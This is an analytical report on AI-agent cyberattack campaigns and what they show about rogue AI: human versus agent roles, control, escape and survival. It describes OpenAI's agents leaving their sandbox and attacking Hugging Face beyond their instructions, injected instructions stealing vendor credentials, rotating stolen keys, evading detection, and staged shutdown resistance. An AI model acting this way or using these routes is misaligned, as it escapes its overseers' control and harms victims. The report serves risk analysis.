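A rogue AI is one that acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and that they can no longer direct or shut down. The agents clearly met the first condition. OpenAI wanted neither the escape nor the attack, and many of the agents knew they were exceeding their instructions.

The agents did not meet the second condition. OpenAI still had the ability to stop them, but failed to do so for 11 days after they got back onto the internet because it did not understand what they were doing. Each agent's part in the attack ended when its run did, and many runs ended on 12 July, before anyone at OpenAI had connected the agents with Hugging Face. OpenAI reported that all work with the research model's family had stopped by 23 July, but then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

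The incident comes closer to the "rogue deployment" that METR had described earlier in the year. OpenAI had launched these agents, but it had not permitted the attack and did not know about it. METR had expected a rogue deployment to be small and not very robust, which fits what happened in July fairly well.

The judgment that this was not rogue AI depends mainly on evidence that the agents never ran a model outside OpenAI's control and did not resist when the company stopped them. That evidence comes almost entirely from OpenAI, because METR's investigation covered events only up to 13 July and excluded the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The judgment would change if investigators found that agents had kept a copy of the model running on someone else's computers, or had used the stolen monitoring credentials to hide a run that OpenAI then could not stop.

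## Which jobs humans still did, and why

In the OpenAI incident, agents picked the victim and broke in without asking anyone. In the state campaigns, people still chose most of the targets and stayed involved in the intrusions. The published reports often do not make clear whether this was because the agents failed at some jobs or because the operators wanted to keep certain decisions for themselves.

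### The seven jobs compared

The table shows who did each of the seven jobs in the six main operations. "Shared" means that people and agents each did part of the job. Some entries are inferences. For example, no entry in the second row is "agent", because somebody had to supply a model before any agent could act.

| Job | GTG-1002 | GTG-20006 | GTG-10007 | Vapor Panda | exploit_agent | OpenAI's agents |
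|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Human | Human | Shared | Human | Not reported | Agent |
| Obtaining models and infrastructure | Human | Shared | Human | Human | Human | Shared |
| Building and repairing the workflow | Human | Shared | Shared | Human | Human | Shared |
| Approving risky steps | Human | Shared | Not reported | Not reported | Agent | Agent |
| Checking results | Shared | Shared | Shared | Not reported | Not reported | Agent |
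| Using what was stolen | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Agent |
| Recovering after disruption | Not reported | Agent, for malware only | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Shared |

Fourteen of the 42 entries are "not reported", and nine of those are in the last two rows. Outsiders rarely see a ministry reading stolen files, and a provider that has banned a group cannot watch it start again elsewhere.

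According to Zorz, Vapor Panda's operator stepped in at decision points. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the agents had to wait for an answer, as GTG-1002's agents did. This matters because agents that never have to wait can keep working while the operator sleeps.

People can also make these decisions without understanding them. Anthropic describes how affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, gave an agent a general goal and left the details to it. The affiliates may often not have understood the networks they were stealing from.

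### Telling inability from choice

We can check whether agents could have done a job by looking for another operation in which they did it. In a case that Kaspersky published in November 2026, Chinese-speaking attackers targeted educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. Zorz reports that they broke in manually through a compromised database server, explored for about a day, and then showed no activity for two weeks. They then installed a program that took its commands from CyberStrikeAI. Within two minutes, the agent had secured its access and examined the machine. It spent about five hours mapping the network. A few days later, it moved between machines, collected passwords and exported a database in less than an hour.

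Vapor Panda's agents and exploit_agent both broke into networks, so this case doesn't show that agents can only explore a network after someone else gets in. The attackers in Kaspersky's case may have gained access before their agent was ready, which would explain the two quiet weeks. GTG-10007 reversed this division of work, with automated workflows finding openings and people joining in once there was one to use.

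The operations used different models against different targets, so the comparison is rough. It can show that agents did a job in one operation, but not that another group's agents would have managed it against their own targets.

### Checking what the agents claimed

Checking results is the clearest example of a job that people did because the agents did it badly. If GTG-1002's operators could have trusted the agents' claims, they probably would not have had skilled people check them.

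By 2026 several attackers had automated part of the checking, according to Anthropic's September report. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, used a workflow that retested each finding for working access before adding it to a report. GTG-50029, a French-speaking hacktivist, had agents vet findings from different models. The ShinyHunters affiliates ran stolen credentials through purpose-built login tests. OpenAI's agents also checked their findings, without being told to. OpenAI reports that on 10 July one of them found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials and confirmed that the accounts could make changes on the platform before it told the other agents.

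The limit GTG-1002 ran into was therefore at least partly a weakness of its scaffolding. Attackers could get round it by adding tests that did not rely on the model's own description of what had happened. Anthropic does not report how many false claims these tests missed.

A login test can't show whether a document is worth reading, though. In 2026, Anthropic still counted reviewing results among the jobs that humans kept. If people had been reviewing results only to catch invented passwords, we would expect them to review less as automatic tests spread. People probably do some of the remaining review to judge how valuable the documents are, which depends on what the sponsor already knows and wants to find out.

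### Approving break-ins and thefts

GTG-1002's operators approved the break-in, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data. Anthropic doesn't say why these steps needed human approval. Lack of skill probably doesn't explain the last approval, because the agents had already found, copied and sorted the data. GTG-20006 later let scheduled jobs copy victims' cloud files with nobody present.

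A state may want humans to make this decision, however capable its agents are. A theft that the victim discovers may lead to sanctions, expelled diplomats or retaliation, and some official will have to answer for it. But no published evidence shows that GTG-1002's operators considered these consequences.

Two other explanations fit the evidence about as well. In Anthropic's worked example, the human reviews the findings and approves the data in one short session, so the approval may have been meant mainly to catch results the AI had invented. Anthropic also says the decision covered the "scope and retention" of the data, which sounds more like deciding what was worth storing than weighing a diplomatic risk.

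GTG-20006 doesn't fit well with the idea that states leave this decision to humans because they fear exposure. Anthropic links the group to Russian intelligence, yet the group let software copy files on a timer. It may have had less to fear from exposure because many of its targets were in Ukraine, and Russia was already at war there. Or its operators may have thought that choosing each victim themselves gave them enough control.

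The evidence that agents can work without human approval is stronger for break-ins. exploit_agent attacked without it. GTG-50020 also pointed a publicly available testing platform at live web applications and let the agents exploit whatever they found, unsupervised. Neither attacker had much to lose from a failed attempt, and waiting for a human would have slowed them down. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that researchers used language models to produce working exploits for two PaperCut flaws within a day of the flaws' disclosure. At that speed, an attacker who waits overnight for approval may find that rivals have already broken in or that the owners have installed the patch.

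Sometimes it is hard, even in principle, to separate what the agent couldn't do from what humans chose to keep doing themselves. An operator may insist on approving each break-in because the agent occasionally makes a foolish mistake and the group can't risk alerting a particular ministry. That is a choice, but the operator would probably drop the approval step if the agent became more reliable. An operator who has to justify each attack to a superior might keep the step even if the agent never made a mistake. A provider reading the logs would see the same brief approval in both cases.

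### Choosing targets and supplying the means

Agents can evidently pick a target once they have a goal. OpenAI's agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold something useful for their tests, and GTG-10007's scanning workflow added to its own list of exposed systems. In the state campaigns, people supplied the goal and usually named the victim. Humans probably kept this job by choice, because an intelligence service wants answers to particular questions and would have little use for an agent that picked its own. But none of the cases tests whether an agent could turn a broad question, such as what a rival government plans to do about a trade dispute, into a good list of victims.

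Vapor Panda's operators also supplied information, which neither inability nor choice fully explains. Zorz reports that, besides the mail-server data from 2022, an operator gave the agents a key to the Greek government body's remote-access network and said it came from an email leak in May 2024. As far as the transcripts show, the agents had no access to the group's old files, so they had not overlooked the key. If the operators had put those files into the campaign memory, the agents might have matched the key to the network themselves.

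People also built most of the workflows, and this work was an obstacle for GTG-1002 in 2025. By late 2026, hackers could download much of the scaffolding, and OpenAI's agents had worked out their own rules for sorting messages, sharing tools and resolving conflicts between agents. GTG-20006's operators still edited the instructions to refine workflows. Anthropic does not say whether the operators had tried having an agent do this editing.

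Criminals have automated more of the work of getting AI models and accounts than spies are known to have. According to Anthropic, when a criminal it calls GTG-50020 stole an AI vendor's access keys, the attacks automatically switched to using them. GTG-50020 also ran bots that signed up for accounts at exchanges and online marketplaces. The bots used commercial services to solve CAPTCHAs, got through the identity checks, and saved the verified accounts for later.

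Anthropic does not say how much of this work a model did, but the bots show that a person can set up a supply of accounts once instead of opening each one by hand. None of the state groups is known to have done this, though a provider would have had trouble detecting it.

### What the 832 banned accounts show

The operations in the table are unusual, so they are a poor guide to what most attackers leave to AI. The largest published sample comes from Guru and colleagues, who analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised each account's activity and matched the hacking techniques in each summary to MITRE's catalogue, which produced 13,873 observations.

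Most of these attackers used Claude to prepare, with 560 of them, or 67 percent, using it to develop malware. Only 54, or 6.5 percent, used it for *lateral movement*, which means moving from one machine to another inside a victim's network. GTG-1002, GTG-20006, GTG-10007 and Vapor Panda all used agents for lateral movement, so they resemble a small minority of the attackers in the sample, which ends before most of the 2026 campaigns.

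The low figure does not show that Claude was bad at lateral movement. An attacker who never gets into a network has no use for lateral movement, and others may have done it by hand or with another company's model. To learn how often intruders hand this job to AI, we would need to know how many of the 832 got inside a network. GTG-1002's agents were already moving laterally in September 2025, halfway through the study period.

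Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, adding points for the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm requested, and the actual or potential impact. Because they added the parts instead of multiplying them, an account could score fairly high without any known victim. They say the score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

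The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half-year to 56 percent in the second. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Part of that difference may come from the scoring method, since a model that acts inside a victim's network will normally count as contributing more to the harm than one that helps write a phishing email.

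The rise is consistent with a real change in what attackers asked Claude to do. From one half-year to the next, searches for user accounts on compromised systems became 8.9 percent more common and automated data theft 6.2 percent more common, while development of malware and other tools fell by 12 percent. The median number of techniques stayed at 16, so the typical attacker was not simply using Claude for more things.

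But Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 100 risky and 200 ordinary attackers were active in each half-year. If Anthropic first caught half of each group, 33 percent of the banned accounts would be risky. If it later caught all the risky ones and 40 percent of the ordinary ones, the share would be 56 percent, although the attackers hadn't changed. Anthropic was improving its detection of hacking during the period, and nobody outside the company can tell how much difference this made.

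A sample of banned accounts also leaves out anyone Anthropic missed or who used other models, including open-weight models on their own hardware. The most careful state groups are likely to be among them. Guru and colleagues kept only accounts with enough detail to identify techniques, which probably favours heavy Claude users. They use "account" and "actor" almost interchangeably, although GTG-1002 alone had many accounts.

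The catalogue's biggest gap for comparing human roles is that it records techniques but not who was in charge. Eighty percent of the attackers used Claude Code, which can run commands itself, but some may have approved every command and others none. The sample therefore shows which tasks attackers used Claude for, but not how many of them could have left it to work unsupervised.

### Autonomy and harm

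In September 2026 Anthropic concluded that human operators had kept "the decisions that matter most to them", naming target selection, turning findings into money, and reviewing results. Anthropic could see what the operators did but not why, although its wording implies that they kept these jobs by choice. There is good evidence that they began reviewing results because they had to.

The conclusion about money also rests on the criminal cases in the report. Anthropic can watch an extortionist set a price, but it has published nothing about what an intelligence service did with the documents it stole. The row for using stolen material is therefore almost empty, and the criminal cases don't justify filling it with "human".

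Anthropic adds that greater autonomy makes an operation faster, larger and cheaper, but that the severity of the harm depends on many other factors. A human directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins Anthropic reported. The two espionage operations support this, since GTG-10007's unattended agents collected only public documents, while GTG-20006 stole national identity records with a human choosing each target.

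More autonomy can still increase the total harm, even if the worst single break-in is no worse than before. Anthropic points out that cheaper attacks make it worthwhile to target victims who would not have been worth a skilled hacker's time. One ShinyHunters affiliate, with agents doing nearly all of the work, extracted more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours. A human team could have carried out each of these thefts, but might not have bothered with the smaller companies.

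### The expert review of early 2026

In their International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues found that AI systems were automating more and more parts of cyberattacks but could not carry out a whole attack without people. They also found that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world, and they cited GTG-1002 as a semi-autonomous case. The report came out on 3 February 2026, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

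Their explanation was that agents could not reliably complete long, multi-stage attacks, because they issued irrelevant commands, lost track of the operation and failed to recover from simple errors. Humans therefore set the strategy, split the work into manageable pieces and stepped in when something went wrong.

The test results behind this judgment were uneven. In a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one AI system found 77 percent of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software. Another system finished in the top 3 percent of a hacking contest for high-school students but solved nothing in a professional one. Most tests covered single skills, not a complete attack, so even the good results were weak evidence that an agent could combine those skills.

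Later cases overtook some of this within months:

- Splitting up the work no longer requires a human. ARTEX's main agent hands tasks to planners and workers, and one of OpenAI's agents gave out hundreds of assignments that nobody had asked it to organise. Even in GTG-1002, Claude did much of the splitting, so this reason was already weak when the review came out.
- Attackers have found a way round the problem of agents losing track. Vapor Panda's agents shared a store of facts and goals, and GTG-10007's could resume a campaign from saved files. The models may forget as easily as before, but the software remembers for them.
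- Agents now recover from many technical failures. Vapor Panda's moved on to another route when one was blocked. Recognising that defenders have discovered the intrusion is harder, and one of OpenAI's agents mistook its lockout for an overloaded service.

ARTEX produces conspicuous traffic, which suggests that irrelevant commands are still common. The users of exploit_agent could tolerate them, but a spy inside a ministry's network can't, so state groups probably still have a reason to keep a human involved.

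exploit_agent has also overtaken the statement that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack, at least for the short path from a patch to an attempted break-in. Riley reports that Google thinks attackers may find it more efficient to aim models at patched flaws than to hunt for unknown ones, because there is a limited amount of material to search. That makes the task easier to automate than a months-long intrusion, and so a weaker test of what Bengio and colleagues had doubted.

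The Hugging Face intrusion is a better test because it lasted several days and no human directed it. It shows that agents can complete a long attack with many stages. It is less clear whether they can do so *reliably*, the word Bengio and colleagues used, because this was a single intrusion involving about 700 agents, and many of them could fail as long as a few succeeded.

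## What state campaigns do and do not show about rogue AI

People who see state hacking campaigns as a warning about rogue AI rely on four claims:

1. To last, a rogue AI would need the abilities that make a state hacking group hard to get rid of.
2. AI agents supplied some of those abilities in the campaigns.
3. The agents would still have had those abilities without their operators and the state behind them.
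4. An AI could come to use such abilities for aims that nobody gave it.

The cases are fairly good evidence for the claim about what agents supplied. They are weaker evidence of how agents would manage alone, and they can show very little about an AI's own aims, because the agents in a state campaign are following orders.

### What a rogue AI would need

In March 2026 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, by Ee, Rosen and colleagues. The report defines such agents as AI systems that can plan and carry out whole hacking campaigns unsupervised. At a minimum, a system must match ten experienced hackers working for several months with up to $1 million, roughly the level of a major ransomware gang. The authors' summary in Just Security, *When AI Runs the Operations*, gives a higher threshold of "tens" of hackers and at least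 $1 million.

Graham, of Anthropic, estimated that Claude did the work of a ten-person team in GTG-1002, a 2025 espionage campaign. The campaign still fell short of the threshold, because its agents waited for a human every few hours and the definition requires months of work without one.

A rogue AI that only had to keep running may need less skill than a state hacking campaign, because it would not need to break into targets such as ministries. Criminal botnets run simple programs on hijacked devices, but Ee and colleagues point out that these botnets remain active for years despite police efforts.

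A rogue AI would need somewhere to run, which is a much bigger problem for a language model than for a worm. The open-weight model Llama 3.1-405B takes up about 812 gigabytes, more than 200,000 times as much as the main file of WannaCry, a worm that spread around the world in 2017. Ee and colleagues expect the first fully autonomous hacking system to need tens to hundreds of high-end AI chips. A rogue AI could send its traffic through hijacked home routers, as Volt Typhoon did, but it could not run on them.

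### Five tactics and the evidence for them

Ee and colleagues list five tactics that an agent, or the people behind it, would need to keep an operation going. The table compares these tactics with the cases, including the OpenAI incident and the criminal ones.

| Tactic | Evidence from the cases | Shown? |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up and maintaining infrastructure | GTG-20006's workflows registered domains and set up hosting; nobody has reported an agent running its own model | Partly |
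| Coordinating many agents | Lead agents directed subagents and shared notes with them; OpenAI's agents organised themselves | Yes |
| Acquiring computing power and money | Attackers ran agents on stolen model access; nobody has reported an agent paying for its own computing | Partly |
| Evading detection and shutdown | Agents rebuilt malware that security products had detected; nobody has reported one surviving an attempt to shut it down | Detection partly, shutdown not at all |
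| Adapting and improving | Agents changed routes, repaired tools and wrote exploits; nobody has reported one retraining a model | Partly |

The gaps in the table are weak evidence that agents lack these abilities. Ee and colleagues note that people directing an operation can set up the infrastructure and restart the system after a shutdown. A state group that can quickly rent a server itself has little reason to test whether its agent could do so.

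State campaigns would also rarely show an agent improving itself, even if it could. An agent can rewrite its scaffolding while it works, which may bring out skills the model already has but is unlikely to add new ones. Retraining could add them, but it takes data, expertise and a lot of computing power. A state would normally retrain the model at home and then deploy the improved version, since a mistake during a live intrusion could expose the campaign.

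Ee and colleagues give one reason this might change. Operators risk leaving traces that lead back to them every time they step in, so a state might come to prefer an agent that can recover by itself.

### Skills that carry over, and stolen access to models

Many of the agents' skills do not depend on who gives the orders or for what purpose. GTG-1002's agents resumed work from saved notes after several days, GTG-20006's repaired their malware, and Vapor Panda's tried another route when one failed. The Morris worm could do none of these things, so these campaigns are a better guide to rogue AI than older malware is.

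In two of the cases in its September report, Anthropic found attackers who had stopped paying for the models. This partly answers the objection that somebody was paying for them.

GTG-50029, the French-speaking hacktivist, attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen access keys. The hacktivist had written a program that searched published software for keys people had accidentally left in it and checked which ones worked. Requests rotated among the keys, so they blended in with the rightful owners' traffic. The hacktivist got inside at least 14 of 42 targets and tampered with the backups at one of them, so that restoring the system would have infected it again.

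GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking criminal, planted instructions in an automated system that an AI vendor used for evaluations. The system followed them and handed over its credentials, including keys to several providers' models. The criminal's attacks then switched to using the vendor's keys. Anthropic writes that this switch happened automatically, but it's unclear whether software made it or people did it routinely. A follow-up campaign used similar methods on about thirty AI companies in four days.

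These cases show that attackers can keep agents working for weeks at someone else's expense. If a program can find, test and rotate keys, an agent could in principle run it for its own benefit. But a person built the hacktivist's program and decided what the agents would do with the access.

An attacker with a stolen key also still runs the model on the provider's servers, which Ee and colleagues consider a single point of failure. Rotating among many keys limits the damage when one is cancelled, but Anthropic still disrupted the campaign.

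A key normally gives access only to models that the provider offers its customers, so an unreleased rogue AI could use one to run those models but not copies of itself. GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

### What operators and governments supplied

People supplied the models, set the goals and refined the workflows in these campaigns, as the table of human roles in the previous section shows. This is the best argument against drawing strong conclusions about rogue AI from them.

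A government can also pay for servers and protect its hackers from arrest. A rogue AI would have no such sponsor, and its developer would be trying to shut it down.

Those who find the comparison useful can reply that some of this support has proved replaceable. GTG-1002's operators had to build their scaffolding, but a year later Vapor Panda used a framework that anyone could download. The hacktivist broke into a third of the targets without government backing. Anthropic concludes that state and criminal groups now differ mainly in their goals rather than their sophistication.

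That reply is more convincing about tools than about money. Ee and colleagues think an agent could earn or steal cryptocurrency, because anyone can create a wallet without proving who they are. They expect laundering larger sums to require forged documents, shell companies or human accomplices. In the extortion cases, the money demanded was meant for people, and nobody has reported an agent spending the proceeds on its own survival.

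A rogue AI would also find it hard to replace the safe territory that a state gives its hackers, because its chips have to be somewhere and the police can seize them. Ee and colleagues suggest that it might pay corrupt officials or a militia in a weak state to protect its computers, much as scam centres in Myanmar pay for protection. This is speculation, and none of the cases involved anything similar.

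Bans would not stop an agent that ran an open-weight model on its own hardware, and the agent would not have to steal its own files from a developer. But it would be less capable. The research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trail the best closed ones in hacking skill by six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026). Defenders with access to the closed models can use those months to find and fix flaws.

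### Tests without human help

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, uses simulated networks to test directly whether a model can break into a network without people. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. A newer version succeeded in 6 of 10. It also completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

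AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and AISI did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, failed to do so in every run.

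*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test network with separate corporate, management and research sections, software that looked for malicious activity on its computers, and a dedicated machine for administrators. The models started on a computer connected to the network, with no network account. AISI told them only to take control of the research section's Windows systems. They formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools.

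Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Twelve successes in a row would be unlikely if the model's true success rate were below about 78 percent. It took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the title presumably refer to the newer model's fastest run.

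The cost of each run matters as much as the success rate. Thieves using stolen model access have run up bills of more than $100,000 in a single day for some victims, enough to pay for nearly 600 runs.

AISI listed the test's limits. It had turned off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' protections for passwords. The network was small, had no real users and did not use cloud services, unlike those of most organisations. A misconfigured router also let the models send traffic that seemed to come from inside the network, so they could skip the outer machines they were supposed to break into first. But AISI thought better scaffolding, a bigger budget or human guidance could have improved the results.

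The most important limit on what the run shows about rogue AI is that nobody was defending the network. The security software could raise an alarm, but no person or AI was there to respond. The run also ended once the model obtained the administrator's password data. A spy or a rogue AI would then have to stay in the network, which is harder.

Active defenders can make a large difference, although they don't always. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes an exercise by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, in which human testers got into two organisations. A water facility quickly isolated the intruders and stopped them going further, but a government organisation failed to act on its security alerts.

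Some evidence suggests that models are improving more slowly at hiding than at breaking in. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100 percent on finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion, it scored 52 percent, compared with 51 percent for Sol. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with AISI's result for the same model, but the two organisations may mean different things by "hardened", and the router mistake may have made AISI's network easier to break into.

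#### Copying itself to another computer

Taking over an office network does not give a large model a new place to run. Researchers therefore also test the steps an AI would need to take to copy itself elsewhere, such as renting computers. Ee and colleagues draw on RepliBench, a set of such tests published in April 2025. In these tests, agents could rent cloud computers through the providers' programming interfaces, but they failed every identity check and struggled against even moderately realistic security.

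Those results are old for this field, and attackers have since found ways around identity checks. GTG-50020's bots opened verified accounts at exchanges and marketplaces. The criminal behind GTG-50020 also sent people to imitation websites where they completed a real identity check, and then took over their verified sessions. An agent could use the same methods, but in this case a criminal set them up. Completing each step separately in a test is also much easier than completing all of them in order while a developer searches for the missing copy.

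#### When such systems might arrive

Ee and colleagues suggest 2028 to 2030 as a reasonable guess for when fully autonomous hacking systems could become feasible. They base this on the length of tasks that agents complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. For software tasks, METR found that GPT-5.2 could handle tasks of just over six and a half hours in December 2025, and that this length doubled about every seven months. At that rate, reaching one month of work (about 192 hours) would take 4.9 doublings, which gives late 2028. For hacking tasks, AISI measured 1 hour and 20 minutes in about mid-2025, with a doubling time of eight months. Reaching one month of work would then take 7.2 doublings, which gives spring 2030.

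They call the calculation naive, and small changes to its assumptions move the dates considerably. If a campaign required six-month tasks instead of one-month tasks, the range would be 2030 to 2032. If both doubling times were half as long, it would be roughly mid to late 2027. A 50 percent success rate may also be too low a standard, because an intruder who makes a mistake may not get another chance. With 80 percent reliability, GPT-5.2 could complete only tasks of up to 55 minutes.

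AISI's 2026 results suggest that AI systems will have the necessary hacking ability before 2030. In eight months, the best models went from sometimes beating a weak network to always beating a much stronger one. But the 15.4 hours can't be used in the calculation, because they measure the model's working time, not a skilled person's. A system also needs to be able to hide, pay for itself and recover, so the date depends on whichever of these abilities develops most slowly. If Epoch AI's gap holds, open-weight models could match the Zero Energy results around mid-2027.

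### Following orders and having aims

Claude worked for GTG-1002 because the group's cover story gave it reason to think the work was authorised. This shows that Claude's safeguards were too weak, but not that Claude would act against the people responsible for it. An agent that does what it's told should, if anything, be easier to switch off.

Ee and colleagues describe three ways operators could still lose control of a hacking agent. The agent's aims may drift from what the operators intended, an enemy may take it over by feeding it instructions, or many agents may affect one another in unforeseen ways. The evaluation system that gave GTG-50020 its credentials is a small example of a takeover. OpenAI's agents went beyond their instructions and encouraged one another to attack Hugging Face. Neither example comes from a state campaign, and no state group has reported losing control of its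 agents, although it would have good reason to keep that secret.

Losing control of an AI system briefly is also different from losing it for good. Ee and colleagues expect that an early escaped system might run out of money or computing power. To stay free, it would have to keep pursuing the same aims while its operators tried to reprogram it or used a built-in kill switch. The operators would know its code, its servers and many of its passwords, an advantage that a hacking group's victims rarely have.

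State programmes could still make a serious loss of control more likely. As Just Security notes, systems built to defeat defences and sustain operations would also be the most likely to be able to resist shutdown. A government that trains an agent to survive without contact from its operators is teaching it a skill a rogue AI would need, even if the agent remains obedient.

Tests without a malicious operator are better evidence of what agents do on their own initiative. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations.

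Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. These cases are weaker evidence of a willingness to break rules, because a model may have believed its targets were part of the exercise.

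All of these agents were working on tasks people had given them. The incidents are evidence that agents sometimes overstep their instructions to finish a task, which is worrying, but they are not evidence that agents have lasting aims of their own or try to survive. Ee and colleagues cite experiments in which models resisted being switched off in staged scenarios. A state campaign is unlikely to show whether its agents would do the same, because the operators want them to keep running.

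### The campaigns nobody caught

Almost all of this evidence comes from operations that somebody discovered, and the most careful groups are the least likely to be among them.

Suppose 20 groups run hacking agents, ten of them noisy and ten quiet. If investigators caught 90 percent of the noisy groups and 10 percent of the quiet ones, the public would hear about nine noisy groups and one quiet one. It would then look as if nearly all the groups ran noisy agents, although half ran quiet ones.

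This matters most for judging how long an agent can last. The campaigns that would best show an agent staying hidden for a year are the least likely to have been found, so the lack of a known case is only weak evidence that agents can't do it.

Selection can also make agents look more capable than they usually are. Anthropic picked the most notable cases for its September report, so a group whose agents only tried and failed to guess passwords would be unlikely to be featured. The published cases can show that something is possible, but not how common it is or how often it fails.

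Even a company with complete records can miss an incident. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found three break-ins. In August it found a fourth, from January, in a set of transcripts the search had overlooked. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for review, and this turned up nothing else as serious. That is fairly reassuring about Anthropic's own tests, but nobody can run such a search for open-weight models running on other people's computers.

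Investigators might also detect a rogue AI but mistake its actions for an operation directed by people. Ee and colleagues imagine an escaped American agent that Western researchers at first take for a Chinese military group. Hugging Face's investigators made a similar mistake when they assumed that a person had sent OpenAI's agents. In GTG-1002 and Vapor Panda's campaign, logs or transcripts of the operators' instructions show that people directed the AI. Investigators who have only a victim's records would see the break-in and the stolen files, but might not be able to tell whether anyone had ordered the attack.
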